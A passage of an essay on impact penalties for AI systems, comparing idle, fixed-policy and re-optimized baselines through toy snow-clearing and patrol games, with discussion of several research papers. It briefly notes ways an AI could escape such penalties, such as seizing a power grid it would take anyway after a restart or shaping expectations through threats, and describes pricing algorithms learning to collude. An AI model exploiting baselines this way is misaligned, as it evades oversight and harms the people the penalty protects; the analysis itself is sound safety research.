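| Follower frozen at L | 1, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Follower free to respond with R | 3, 2 | +1 | +1 |

The switch hurts both players if the follower stays at L, and helps both if she responds.

Suppose T is an AI at work and B is the same AI idling. The follower gets 1 in the real world. If we keep her at L in the idle world, she gets 0, so the AI appears to help her. If we let her respond, she gets 2, so the AI appears to harm her. A penalty on absolute change would be 1 in both cases, while a losses-only penalty would be 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

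The follower can respond to the leader's commitment only if she knows about it. A public commitment to B gets the leader 3, but if the commitment is secret, the follower stays at L and the leader gets 1. (*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* gives 2 in its discussion of the secret case, but the payoffs it uses for its other calculations give 1.)

The leader can do even better by committing to a mix of the two actions. If the leader plays T with probability $p$, the follower expects $p$ from L and $2(1-p)$ from R, so she is willing to play R if $p$ is at most 2/3. The leader gets 3.5 by playing T half the time and about 3.67 by playing it two thirds of the time. If $p$ is higher than 2/3, the follower switches to L and the leader gets at most 2. So in the version with an AI, the follower would keep playing R even if the AI idled only one day in three, provided she knew about it.

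She also has to believe that the leader will keep the commitment. If she plays R, the leader can get 4 instead of 3 by going back to T. If she expects this, she plays L. Even if she knows the AI is idle now, her best response depends on how long she expects it to stay idle.

### When keeping a policy is already a best response

Fixed and re-optimized policies give the same result if the AI idles for a single step, everyone sees it, and everyone already has a subgame-perfect policy. Such a policy includes the best response to an AI that has just idled, so nobody needs a new one.

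*Reasoning about Causality in Games* includes an example with two warehouse robots. The first fulfills orders and can move quickly, with a one-third chance of breaking something, or slowly, with no risk. The second sees which the first does and decides whether to patrol, which costs it 1 and lets it repair any damage. It earns 6 if everything ends up in good condition, so it gets 5 if it patrols. If it doesn't patrol, it expects 4 when the first robot moves quickly and gets 6 when the first moves slowly.

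The strategies in which the first robot moves quickly and the second always patrols form a Nash equilibrium, but not a subgame-perfect one, because patrolling after a slow trip lowers the second robot's payoff by 1. Suppose someone then slows down the first robot without warning. If the second robot's policy is always to patrol, it gets 5 under fixed policies and 6 under re-optimized ones. If its policy is to patrol only after a quick trip, it gets 6 under both.

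This works only if the players can see the change. The burglar's policy, however rational, can't respond to an idle robot he doesn't know about, so the two assumptions still give different results in the original patrol game.

The agreement also holds for only one idle step. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, players choose on the assumption that everyone will play the equilibrium from then on, so when the AI skips a step, they respond as if it will resume on the next one. This is reasonable for a stepwise baseline, in which the AI skips only its latest action. But to catch delayed effects, Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. let the imagined AI stay idle for longer. In a model that holds people's policies fixed, at every step people would then expect the AI to resume on the next one, even though it never does.

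### One morning or a whole winter

Suppose the snow robot idles for $d$ snowy mornings in a row. Shoveling costs the resident 3 a day, or $3d$ in total. He could instead buy a snow blower for 30, which reduces the daily cost to 1, so that he loses $30+d$. The two options cost the same when

$$3d=30+d,\qquad d=15.$$

A resident who expects the robot back tomorrow would lose 3 by shoveling or 31 by buying and using the snow blower, so he shovels. If he wakes up each morning for 30 days still expecting the robot back the next day, he shovels every time and loses 90. A resident who knows from the start that the robot will be gone for 30 days buys the snow blower and loses 60.

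The first resident chose his best response to a single idle morning 30 times and lost 30 more than he had to. If someone had told him after $k$ mornings how long the robot would be away, he could have bought the snow blower then and lost $3k+30+(30-k)=60+2k$. Each morning without that information adds 2 to his loss, until day 15, when the snow blower can no longer save him money.

He doesn't have to be certain that the robot is gone. If it has a probability $r$ of returning each morning, he can expect $1/r$ idle mornings, including today. Shoveling would cost him $3/r$ on average and the snow blower $30+1/r$, so he should buy it if $r$ is below 1/15.

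A real resident would probably start out expecting the robot back and gradually become less sure. Suppose he shovels for 14 mornings and buys the snow blower on the 15th:

| Idle mornings | Always expects the robot back tomorrow | Knows how long it will be gone | Waits, then buys on day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 | 45 | 45 | 73 |
| 30 | 90 | 60 | 88 |
| 100 | 300 | 130 | 158 |

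Over a single morning, the choice of resident makes no difference. Over 30 mornings, the resident who waits does little better than the one who always expects the robot back. Over 100, his results are much closer to those of the resident who knew.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between post-policy and pre-policy interventions with a repeated game. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. If the mouse can learn only from earlier rounds, it can adapt to a change made in every round but not to a change made in a single round.

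Going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and going left gets it 30% of the time. Suppose the cheese is now on the left 90% of the time. In the first round after the change, the mouse still goes right and has a 30% chance of getting the cheese. Once it has learned to go left, its chance is 70% again. The researchers measure the effect of a lasting change after the mouse has finished learning, so their pre-policy result leaves out the rounds before that. Those rounds correspond to the mornings before a resident buys the snow blower.

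Some of the actors in an idle world will be machines, which may not adapt at all. Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat doesn't adapt. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. The same is usually true of a trained reinforcement learning policy and its training process. So if a delivery robot has learned to use a path that the snow robot keeps clear, and the snow robot stops, a fixed policy would describe the delivery robot's behavior well until its developers retrain it.

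In the snow game, fixed and re-optimized policies agree for one morning and differ more as the absence gets longer. In the patrol game, they differ at first and then agree. Suppose the robot idles for 30 nights, the residents have no bolts, and they lose 10 every time the burglar breaks in. Under his fixed policy, the burglar avoids any street the robot patrolled in the last week, so he stays away for seven nights and breaks in on the other 23, and the residents lose 230. If he knows from the first night that the robot is idle, they lose 300. For a single idle night, they lose 0 under the fixed policy and 10 if he knows.

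The burglar's fixed policy depends on last week's patrols, so a long absence eventually changes what he does. The resident who waits until day 15 also has a fixed policy, which depends on how many mornings the robot has missed. A designer who has seen only short absences can't tell this resident's policy from that of the resident who will shovel all winter.

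## When people anticipate the AI's own policy

In the reflexive case, people's behavior depends on the policy they expect the AI to follow. The burglar stays off the street because he thinks the robot will be out, so its policy affects him even on nights when it never leaves its shed. The resident who waits until day 15 to buy a snow blower, by contrast, responds to what the robot has done. When designers change the policy in a reflexive case, they also change the baseline they are judging it against.

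### One idle night and a policy of idling

Suppose the burglar gains 4 if he breaks in unseen and loses 12 if the robot catches him. He believes that the robot patrols on any given night with probability $q$, so he expects to gain

$$4(1-q)-12q=4-16q$$

by breaking in, and he does it only if $q$ is below 1/4. The residents lose 10 if he gets in unseen and nothing if the robot catches him. Each patrol also costs them 1 in electricity and wear.

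At first he believes that the robot patrols every night. As long as he believes this, he stays away even on nights when the robot stays in, because he doesn't find out, and the residents save 1 each time. A robot that decides night by night, taking his belief as given, therefore stops patrolling. Once he learns this, $q$ falls to 0, and the residents lose 10 a night to save 1.

Each of the robot's calculations was correct for its own night, but none of them included the effect of the robot's policy on the burglar's belief. Suppose the robot instead picks its patrol nights at random, and the burglar knows how often it goes out but not when:

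| Share of nights with a patrol | Burglar's expected gain from breaking in | What he does | Residents' average cost per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Breaks in | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Breaks in | 8.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | Stays away | 0.3 |
| 1 | −12 | Stays away | 1 |

The cheapest policy is to patrol on slightly more than a quarter of nights, which costs the residents about 0.25 a night.

A robot that reasons night by night might also notice the break-ins and go back out, since a patrol would then cost 1 and prevent a loss of 10. The burglar would learn about the patrols and stay away, the robot would stop again, and the cycle would repeat. In the only equilibrium of this game, both choose at random. The robot is willing to do either if the burglar breaks in with probability 0.1, because a patrol then prevents an average loss of 1, equal to its cost. The burglar is willing to do either if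 $q$ is exactly 1/4. On average, the residents pay 0.25 a night for patrols and lose 10 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.75 to break-ins, for a total of 1. The fixed schedule costs a quarter of that, but only if the burglar believes the robot will stick to it.

### Expectations that come true

With an impact penalty, the robot can end up patrolling because the burglar expects it to, or staying in because he expects it not to. Suppose the robot earns 5 for patrolling, as in the first section, and is penalized by the size of any change it causes in the residents' loss from break-ins. If the burglar expects a patrol, he stays away. The residents then lose nothing whether or not the robot goes out, so patrolling has no impact and the robot patrols for a net 5. If he expects no patrol, he comes. Patrolling would then reduce the residents' loss from 10 to 0 and net the robot 5 − 10 = −5, so it stays in.

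A designer who measures the patrol's impact on this street will therefore get 0 or 10, depending on what the burglar expected when the robot arrived. A losses-only penalty removes the bad outcome because catching a burglar does the residents no harm, so the robot goes out whatever the burglar expects.

### Time inconsistency and Newcomb's problem

Before the first night, the residents do best if the robot commits to patrolling on just over a quarter of nights. On each later night, they do better if it stays in. Economists call this time inconsistency, because the plan that is best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. One remedy is to remove the later choice, for example with a timer that sends the robot out on random nights and that nobody can override. The residents should be willing to pay up to 0.75 a night for the timer, since it reduces their average cost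 from 1 to 0.25.

Stuart Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* applies a similar test to impact penalties. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. He argues that a stepwise idle baseline makes an agent inconsistent in this way. He considers this a fault except in game theory and anthropics. His *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* traces the problem to penalties that optimize over the agent's own future behavior, as attainable utility preservation does when it calculates $Q$-values. That inconsistency can arise with no one else in the environment, whereas the patrol robot's comes from the burglar and would remain even if designers removed the optimization from the penalty.

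Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory, has a similar structure. A predictor who is almost always right offers a player two boxes. One is open and holds a thousand dollars. The other is closed, and the predictor has put a million dollars in it if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected him to take both. Whatever is in the closed box, he gets a thousand dollars more by taking both, yet players who reason this way almost always find the closed box empty. Similarly, if the burglar has already decided to stay away, the residents save 1 when the robot skips a patrol, but burglars will target a street once they know that its robot reasons this way.

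The burglar might also predict individual nights. Suppose the robot patrols on half of all nights, and the burglar predicts its choice correctly 90% of the time. He breaks in whenever he predicts an idle night, since he then meets a patrol only 10% of the time. On nights when the robot chooses to idle, he breaks in 90% of the time, so the residents lose 9 on average. But if someone cuts the robot's power on nights chosen by lottery, he breaks in on half of those nights, and the residents lose 5 on average. The losses differ because the robot's choice to idle is evidence that the burglar predicted an idle night, while a randomly timed power cut is not.

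### The noisy wire and the box

Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact AI has to compare the possibility that the start signal gets through the gas ($X$) with the possibility that the gas interrupts it and the AI never turns on ($\neg X$). The AI has a low impact if the world given $X$ is not too different from the world given $\neg X$. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability, which treats $\neg X$ as evidence about the rest of the world. They note that a counterfactual supposition might be better for someone interested in the AI's expected causal consequences, but they keep conditional probability for simplicity.

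Their wire makes this choice matter less. The gas interrupts the signal for reasons that have nothing to do with the AI's decisions, so the burglar can't predict a failure by studying the robot. A failed signal is like the power cut chosen by lottery. However, this works only if the failure isn't evidence about anything else. Suppose there are storms on 10% of nights, and the wire fails on 1% of stormy nights but only 0.1% of calm ones. If the wire has failed, the probability of a storm is

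$$\frac{0.1\times0.01}{0.1\times0.01+0.9\times0.001}\approx0.53.$$

Burglars stay home in storms, so the conditional baseline would contain fewer break-ins than a causal one, even though turning the robot off doesn't cause storms.

A conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is, so the designers can make the AI almost certain to turn on. They would want this anyway, since they built it to use it. But then everyone in the idle world expects the AI to be on. If the wire fails one night without anyone knowing, the burglar still expects a patrol and stays away. The robot's measured impact is then 0, because expecting a patrol has the same effect in both worlds.

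Armstrong and Levinstein strengthen this effect with a box, a sealed environment meant to stop people from seeing whether the AI is active, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions and not from its existence. Researchers usually propose boxes for a different purpose, to stop an AI from affecting the world. This box works only until the AI does something useful. If the AI is supposed to filter spam but is inactive, its users will notice within a day that nothing has changed in their inbox.

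Another of their proposals measures impact by how much better someone could predict the future if they knew whether the AI had turned on. This measure gives the same result for the patrol robot. The burglar stays away in both worlds, so learning that the wire failed doesn't help anyone predict break-ins.

The wire is therefore a good way to measure the effects of an AI's decisions, but it leaves out the effects of people expecting the AI. Suppose the town dismissed its night watchman because it had ordered the robot. The watchman is gone whether or not the wire fails, so his dismissal isn't counted in the robot's impact. In the comments on her post about baselines, Krakovna, posting as Vika, compared the idle baseline to an AI that is never deployed and gave Armstrong and Levinstein's paper as an example. But an AI that fails to start and an AI that nobody deployed are different baselines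 whenever people have prepared for the AI's arrival. If the town had never ordered a robot, it would still have a watchman, and the burglar would have no reason to expect a patrol.

Krakovna said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that doing nothing is usually well defined in toy environments, which have a "no-op" action, but less well defined in the real world. She thought this might be an obstacle to using impact measures in more realistic settings.

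### Where retrying ends

The designers in the idle world will also eventually find out that their AI didn't start. Armstrong and Levinstein expect them to doubt their estimate of the wire's reliability and try again. This can make the baseline almost the same as the real world. If someone restarts the snow robot after one failed morning, a resident who stays home when he sees snow loses 6 over the winter in the idle world, instead of the 120 he would lose over twenty mornings without the robot. The robot's measured impact then leaves out nearly everything it does that winter.

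The same thing happens to harm. If the robot's salt kills the resident's hedge by spring, a restarted robot would kill it too, so the hedge dies in both worlds. An AI that seizes control of a power grid might get almost no penalty for it if it would also do so after a restart.

Armstrong and Levinstein refer readers to methods published elsewhere for handling the designers' doubts. To stop the AI from taking later attempts into account, they suggest adapting techniques meant to block acausal trade, a kind of bargaining between agents that can't communicate but can predict each other. They don't give details.

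In the comments on his clinginess essay, Turner considered what would happen if people replaced the idle AI with another design. If the new AI is similar enough, it will also simulate a world in which it does nothing and people tweak and reboot it, and the AI in that simulation will do the same. Turner asked where this would end and what the AI would conclude. He guessed that it would end with people trying a completely different kind of agent.

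We can see why the end matters by adding retries to the snow game. The robot earns 5 for clearing the path and is penalized for any change in the resident's loss. He loses 6 if nobody clears it. If the robot idles, the designers replace it in time with probability $r$, and the replacement makes the same decision the robot would. If the replacement would leave the snow, the resident loses 6 in the idle world, so the robot would net −1 by clearing the path, and it also leaves the snow. If the replacement would clear it, the resident loses only $6(1-r)$ on average in the idle world, so the robot nets

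$$5-6(1-r)=6r-1,$$

which is positive if $r$ is above 1/6. Suppose $r$ is 1/2. Leaving the snow is then consistent with itself, and so is clearing it. The definition of the baseline doesn't determine which one the robot does.

If the designers give up after ten attempts, the tenth robot has no replacement, so it leaves the snow. The ninth robot predicts this and leaves it too, and so does every robot before it. But if the designers would instead hire a man with a shovel after the tenth failure, and he comes with probability 1/2, the tenth robot's impact is 3 instead of 6. It then nets 2 and clears the path, as do all the robots before it. The first robot's behavior therefore depends on what people would do after nine more failures, which nobody can observe.

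Turner thought his step-by-step comparison avoided this problem, and that seems mostly right. If both of his simulations continue with the machine idle, people give up on it in both, one step apart, and most of what they build next cancels out. But the comparison avoids the problem only by measuring one step at a time, and a single step may not change what the burglar expects.

### What people expected as the baseline

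If expectations matter this much, designers could use them as the baseline. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested this in an online exchange with Krakovna. He thought people find new information impactful when it changes how good they expect their future to be. Krakovna thought this captured the impact of everything at once. Suppose that on a crowded bus, one person steps on a passenger's foot and another steals her wallet. Comparing her situation with how it was before she boarded includes both. To find one person's impact, Krakovna argued, we should imagine that this person did nothing while the other still acted.

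Shah replied that the most natural comparison, if there is one, is with what the person expected the agent to do. This gives the same answer on the bus, because passengers don't usually expect a particular person to steal their wallet, but a different answer on the road. A stepwise idle baseline compares a driver with one who suddenly goes comatose at the wheel. That would cause accidents and huge traffic jams, so by this measure every driver who keeps driving has an enormous impact on everyone else. Compared with what others expected, normal driving has almost no impact, while falling comatose would have a large one.

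Krakovna accepted that the stepwise baseline has problems, but thought the idle driver should be someone who never left the garage. Shah objected that idling can start at the beginning of an episode in a simulation, but a person's life has no obvious equivalent. If the baseline assumed that other drivers had never left their garages, its roads would always be empty, and each driver would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour.

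She also pointed out that an expectation is itself a counterfactual, since someone has to work out what would have happened if events had unfolded as expected. Using expectations as a baseline would require a lot of subjective information from people, whose expectations may conflict. For example, someone surprised by a friend's behavior may also feel that she should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to implement his baseline in code. He offered it as a prediction of what people would call impactful, and had no strong opinion on the best baseline for a penalty.

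His baseline does correct one odd feature of idle baselines, which assign no impact to an AI that stops working because it is doing exactly what the baseline AI does. If the town has dismissed its watchman and the robot publicly stops patrolling, the residents lose 10 a night. Measured against what they expected, stopping has an impact of 10 and an ordinary patrol has none.

Using people's expectations as the baseline for a penalty, though, would favor an AI with a bad reputation. Suppose the resident thinks there is an 80% chance that the snow robot will break his gate, a loss of 5, so his expected loss is 4. If the robot breaks the gate, he loses 1 more than he expected. If it spares the gate, he loses 4 less. A penalty on absolute change would be four times as large for sparing the gate as for breaking it. A losses-only penalty would be zero for sparing the gate, but only 1 for breaking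 it. An AI could also create such expectations on purpose, for example by threatening to do something and then doing it.

In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested a baseline that doesn't depend on what people say they expect. He proposed training a "dumber" policy to replace idling, so that the baseline reflects what normally happens. An agent using attainable utility preservation could then look for improvements on that policy. For a car, the dumb policy might be to stay in lane at a steady speed, which avoids the problem of the comatose driver. Designers would still have to decide what counts as normal, and people used to that behavior will have planned around it.

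### People who plan for the worst

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 design avoids predicting what people expect from the robot's policy by assuming that they prepare for the worst. For person $h$ with a given goal in state $s$, the value of action $a_h$ is

$$Q_h^m(a_h)=\sum_{a_{-h}}\mu_{-h}(a_{-h})\,\min_{a_r\in\mathcal{A}_r(s)}\,\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,\big[U_h(s')+\gamma_h V_h^m(s')\big].$$

$U_h$ is 1 if the person reaches the goal in the next state $s'$ and 0 if not, and $V_h^m$ is the value of continuing from there, discounted by $\gamma_h$. The inner sum averages over the states that could follow everyone's combined actions $a$. The minimum is over $\mathcal{A}_r(s)$, the actions the robot can still take without breaking a commitment. The outer sum averages over the other people's actions $a_{-h}$, according to the person's fixed beliefs $\mu_{-h}$ about those actions.

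Suppose the resident wants to be at the station by eight. He can use the path, which gets him there only if the robot clears it, or the bus, which gets him there 70% of the time. If the robot hasn't promised anything, it might idle, so the path is worth 0 to him and he takes the bus. If the robot has promised to clear the path, idling is no longer in $\mathcal{A}_r(s)$, so the path is worth 1 and he uses it.

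Because of the minimum, the robot can improve people's prospects by making promises, even if it doesn't know what they want. Heitzig and Potham give the examples of a robot labeling its buttons properly or promising to respond to certain spoken commands. A promise removes actions from $\mathcal{A}_r$ in later states, so it cannot lower the minimum. The robot can also work out how people will behave before it chooses its own policy, which avoids the circularity in the retry problem.

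When the robot measures how much power people really have, it uses its actual policy instead of the worst case. If it intends to clear the path but hasn't said so, the resident still takes the bus, so his chance of reaching the station is 0.7 even though he could have walked. The formula for power applies an exponent greater than 1 to this chance. With an exponent of 2, the goal contributes 0.49, but it would contribute 1 if the robot had promised to clear the path, so the robot gains by telling him.

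It also matters whether the idle counterfactual includes the robot's promises. Suppose the robot promises to clear the path and then does so. If it had made the promise and then idled, the resident would have set out along the path and never reached the station, so the robot has raised his chance from 0 to 1. If it had never made the promise, he would have taken the bus, so the robot has raised his chance from 0.7 to 1. The first counterfactual includes harm that only a broken promise could cause, so it would give a robot that kept its promise a larger penalty on absolute change.

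### How well people can observe a commitment

A promise changes people's plans only if they can rely on it. In the leader and follower game from the previous section, the leader gets 2 without a commitment and 3 with a public commitment to B. Kyle Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and Observability in Games*, showed that in games like this one, the leader can lose this benefit if the follower has even a small chance of misreading the leader's choice. If the follower is sure that the leader has chosen B, she will treat any sighting of T as an error and still respond with R. But then the leader does better by playing T, which gets 4 against R, while B gets 3. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium is the one without commitment, however small the chance of error.

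Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that such games also have a mixed equilibrium with an outcome close to that of full commitment, and argued for selecting it. If the follower in our game sees the leader's choice correctly 99% of the time, there is an equilibrium in which the leader plays T about 2% of the time. The follower plays R whenever she sees B, and about 49% of the time when she sees T. The leader gets about 2.99 on average. The commitment works because the leader sometimes plays T, so the follower has a reason to take a sighting of T seriously.

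The patrol robot's schedule has the same weakness. If the burglar is sure that the robot patrols on 30% of nights, seeing an empty street on any one night doesn't change his estimate, and the robot saves 1 by staying in. The robot has a reason to keep to its schedule only if the burglar responds to what he sees.

In Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper, people adapt to the robot's record, not to its policy. Suppose a burglar counts the robot's patrols over the last 100 nights and breaks in if there were fewer than 25. The robot has patrolled every night so far. If it idles from tonight on, counting tonight as night 1, he first breaks in on night 77, after 76 idle nights. If it patrols tonight and idles from tomorrow on, he first breaks in one night later, on night 78.

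A stepwise penalty that follows both of these futures beyond night 77 will therefore count tonight's patrol as preventing a loss of 10. A penalty that covers only the next 30 nights will show no effect. Designers can thus measure deterrence without letting the burglar choose a new rule, as long as his rule depends on the robot's record and the penalty covers enough nights. The figure of 10 still overstates the value of tonight's patrol if the robot intends to keep patrolling, since 25 patrols in every 100 nights are enough to keep him away. A fixed rule would also miss the effect of an announcement. If the newspaper reports that the town has sold the robot, the burglar won't wait 76 nights before breaking in.

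### Training on behavior that the AI has shaped

Designers usually learn how people behave from data, and an AI that is already at work has influenced those data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general treatment of models that change what they predict. Let $\theta$ be the model or policy that the designers deploy, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of outcomes $z$ that follows, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ the loss. A policy is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the data it produces:

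$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss once we allow for its own effect on the data:

$$\theta_{PO}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Designers have no reason to retrain a stable policy, just as players in a Nash equilibrium have no reason to change their strategies. To find an optimal policy, designers have to predict how people will respond to it, as a Stackelberg leader does.

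Suppose the robot patrols $\theta$ times a week, and there are $z=6-0.5\theta$ attempted break-ins. Each attempt costs 3, and there is a further cost when the number of patrols doesn't match the number of attempts, so the loss is

$$\ell(z;\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2+3z.$$

If designers take the number of attempts $z$ as given, the best number of patrols is also $z$. Designers who start with no patrols see 6 attempts and schedule 6 patrols. Attempts fall to 3, so they schedule 3 patrols, and attempts rise to 4.5. If they keep adjusting, they settle at 4 patrols and 4 attempts, with a loss of 12. If they instead account for the effect of patrols on attempts, the best policy is about 4.67 patrols, with about 3.67 attempts and a loss of 11.5. The extra patrols look wasteful when compared with the attempts in the data, but they reduce the loss by deterring burglars.

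Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two kinds of policy can't be far apart if people don't react much:

$$\|\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\|\le\frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the outcomes move for each unit of change in the policy, $L_z$ limits how steeply the loss changes with the outcomes, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 1 and, for schedules of up to 6 patrols, $L_z$ is 9. The bound is therefore 9 patrols, which is too loose to be useful here because the real gap is 0.67. However, the bound shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and reaches 0 if people don't react.

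Sensitivity also limits the error in a fixed baseline. Designers who have data only from weeks with 4 patrols would predict 4 attempts a week if the robot idled, when there would be 6. This error of 2 is $\varepsilon$ times the 4 patrols removed, and by definition outcomes can't move further than that between the current policy and idling. Designers could therefore estimate the effect of a policy of idling without switching the robot off. They could announce a change from 4 patrols to 5, see attempts fall from 4 to 3.5, and work out that there would be 6 without any patrols.

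That calculation assumes that people respond smoothly, but a single burglar with a threshold doesn't. If the robot reduces its announced patrols from 100% of nights to 60% and then to 30%, he stays away throughout, and a designer might conclude that he doesn't respond to patrols. But if the robot reduces them from 26% to 24%, he starts breaking in every night. No finite $\varepsilon$ bounds that jump, so the bound doesn't apply to him. A city with many burglars, who have different gains and different fears of getting caught, would respond more gradually.

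## How much other agents' responses change measured effects

The payoffs in the snow and patrol games are invented, so they can't be used to measure how much the three assumptions differ in practice. Some evidence comes from a simulated hospital, pricing software and a model of college enrollment in the United States. Only the pricing work includes data on how real competitors behaved after a change.

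### A clinician who can overrule the AI

Suppose an AI recommends a treatment for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinician accepts the recommendation, and the patient dies. A different recommendation would have saved him, either because it was a better treatment or only because the clinician would have overruled the AI and chosen something else.

*Agent-Specific Effects* tells these cases apart by comparing three imagined worlds:

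- In the original world, the AI makes the recommendation it really made.
- In the changed world, the AI makes a different recommendation at one step, and then both the AI and the clinician follow their policies.
- In the mixed world, the AI makes all its original recommendations, but the clinician does what he would have done in the changed world.

The clinician-specific effect is the patient's chance of a good outcome in the mixed world minus his chance in the original one. He died in the original world, so his chance there is 0 and the effect equals his chance in the mixed world.

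Older methods for tracing an effect along one route compare only two worlds, which can give odd results. Suppose the clinician ignores recommendations and takes over whenever the patient becomes critical. A different early treatment could change when he takes over, but one older measure always gives an effect of 0 through him. A modified version of that measure can give a positive effect through a clinician who never overrules the AI.

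The researchers tested their measure on simulated patients. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure, and the clinician accepts it or picks another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier. To give the clinician reasons to overrule the AI, they trained it on a slightly wrong model of the disease, which overrates antibiotics and underrates the blood-pressure drugs. A number $\mu$ sets how much the clinician trusts the AI.

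For each level of trust, the study worked out what every alternative action would have done in 100 failed treatments. It kept the 9,197 alternatives, by either the AI or the clinician, that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. At a trust level of 0.6, the clinician-specific effect was above 0.75 for close to 40% of the AI's actions in this group. In those cases, most of the benefit of a different recommendation could have come through the clinician. The 40% is a share of actions, not of the AI's total effect, and it covers only actions with very large effects in failed treatments. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, and reached 0 when the clinician always accepted the AI's recommendation.

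Nobody can observe the mixed world, so these figures also depend on an assumption about how chance events carry over from one world to another. In a simpler test where the researchers knew the right answer, using the wrong version of this assumption sometimes changed the estimates a lot. The sepsis results stayed much the same under five other versions, which is reassuring but doesn't show that any version is correct.

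### Dividing an effect among those who pass it on

An action's total effect need not equal its effect with everyone's actions replayed plus the effect of everyone's responses alone. In the snow game, the resident loses 10 if the robot idles and he still walks. He loses 6 if the robot clears the path but he stays home, as he would if he saw snow. These losses add up to 16, but under his fixed policy he loses only 6 when the robot idles, because he stays home.

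Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove a formula that does add up:

$$\text{total effect}=\text{effect through agents}-\text{reverse state effect}.$$

We calculate the effect through agents by leaving the action as it was but letting everyone respond as if it had changed. In the snow game, this effect is 6, the amount the resident loses by staying home even though the path is clear. To calculate the reverse state effect, we start from the world where the robot idles, clear the snow, and keep the resident at home. He loses 6 whether or not the snow is cleared, so this effect is 0, and the total is 6 − 0 = 6.

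This formula attributes the resident's whole loss to his response, whereas the earlier calculation of direct and total effects attributed 10 to the snow and −4 to his response. The split depends on where we hold his behavior fixed, as it did with the two kinds of direct effect.

In one simulated sepsis case, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of ventilation at step 10, and the treatment failed. If he had overruled it and given blood-pressure drugs, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The later actions of the clinician and the AI account for 45.6% of that effect, and the change in the patient's condition accounts for the rest. The changed action is the clinician's, so the example measures how a human decision takes effect through the AI's later actions as well as the clinician's. The researchers suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses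 should bear 73.5% of the blame, which attributes the other 26.5% of the effect to those responses.

The effects through single agents don't add up. Across 8,728 alternative actions, the sum of the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects differed from the effect through both agents by up to 95%. The researchers therefore use the Shapley value, which Turner had suggested for dividing responsibility and whose shares always add up to the total. But it divides an effect already calculated with fixed policies, so it doesn't show which baseline is right.

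All the total effects in both papers are measured under fixed policies. Each experiment changes one action without warning, which makes it a post-policy intervention. The clinician's trust stays the same however often the AI is wrong, and the AI never learns what the clinician tends to overrule. The experiments therefore separate the effects that pass through people's existing policies from the rest, but they do not measure the effects of re-optimization.

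The eight treatment combinations the AI can recommend also don't include an idle AI. One of them is to give none of the three treatments, but a clinician who trusts the AI will often accept that recommendation too. If the AI made no recommendations, he would have to choose every treatment himself. The simulated clinician could do this easily, because he has a complete treatment policy of his own. A real clinician who had relied on the AI for years might have lost some of his skill at choosing treatments.

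### Algorithms that punish price cuts

Sellers watch each other's prices, so their responses to a price change can matter more than the change itself. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple reinforcement-learning programs compete in a simulated market. In the main version, two sellers each chose one of 15 prices each round and remembered only the prices from the round before. They learned to charge high prices without communicating. In one representative setting, their profit above the competitive level averaged 85% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits.

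To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one trained algorithm to cut its price and let the other respond with the strategy it had learned. The rival punished the cut for a limited time, then prices gradually returned to their high level. If we instead replayed the rival's actions from before the cut, it would keep charging the high price while the other seller took its customers, and the cut would look profitable.

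The threat of this response seems to keep prices high. Algorithms that couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't punish a cut, earned little more than competitive profits. So did algorithms that gave little weight to future profit. When profit in the next round counted for only 35% as much as profit now, the extra profit fell from over 80% of the possible amount to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from the limited choice of prices.

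The forced price cut measures how a rival responds under a fixed policy. A rival that could choose a new strategy might respond differently. In about half of the sessions, each algorithm's strategy was a best response to the other's in the situations that arose. The strategies were very rarely best responses in every possible situation, so they were usually not subgame-perfect, and a forced price cut puts the rival in a situation it has seldom met. The algorithms' mistakes reduced their own payoffs by less than 2% on average, but could cost customers much more.

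The researchers didn't test an idle algorithm, and it isn't obvious what idling means for a program that sets prices. Suppose two gas stations sell 1,000 liters a day between them, each at a margin of 12 cents a liter, so drivers pay €120 a day in margins. If one station cut its margin to 8 cents and the other didn't respond, it would sell 800 liters. But the other would match the cut at once, and they would split sales evenly again. The station that cut would earn €40 instead of €60, so neither cuts.

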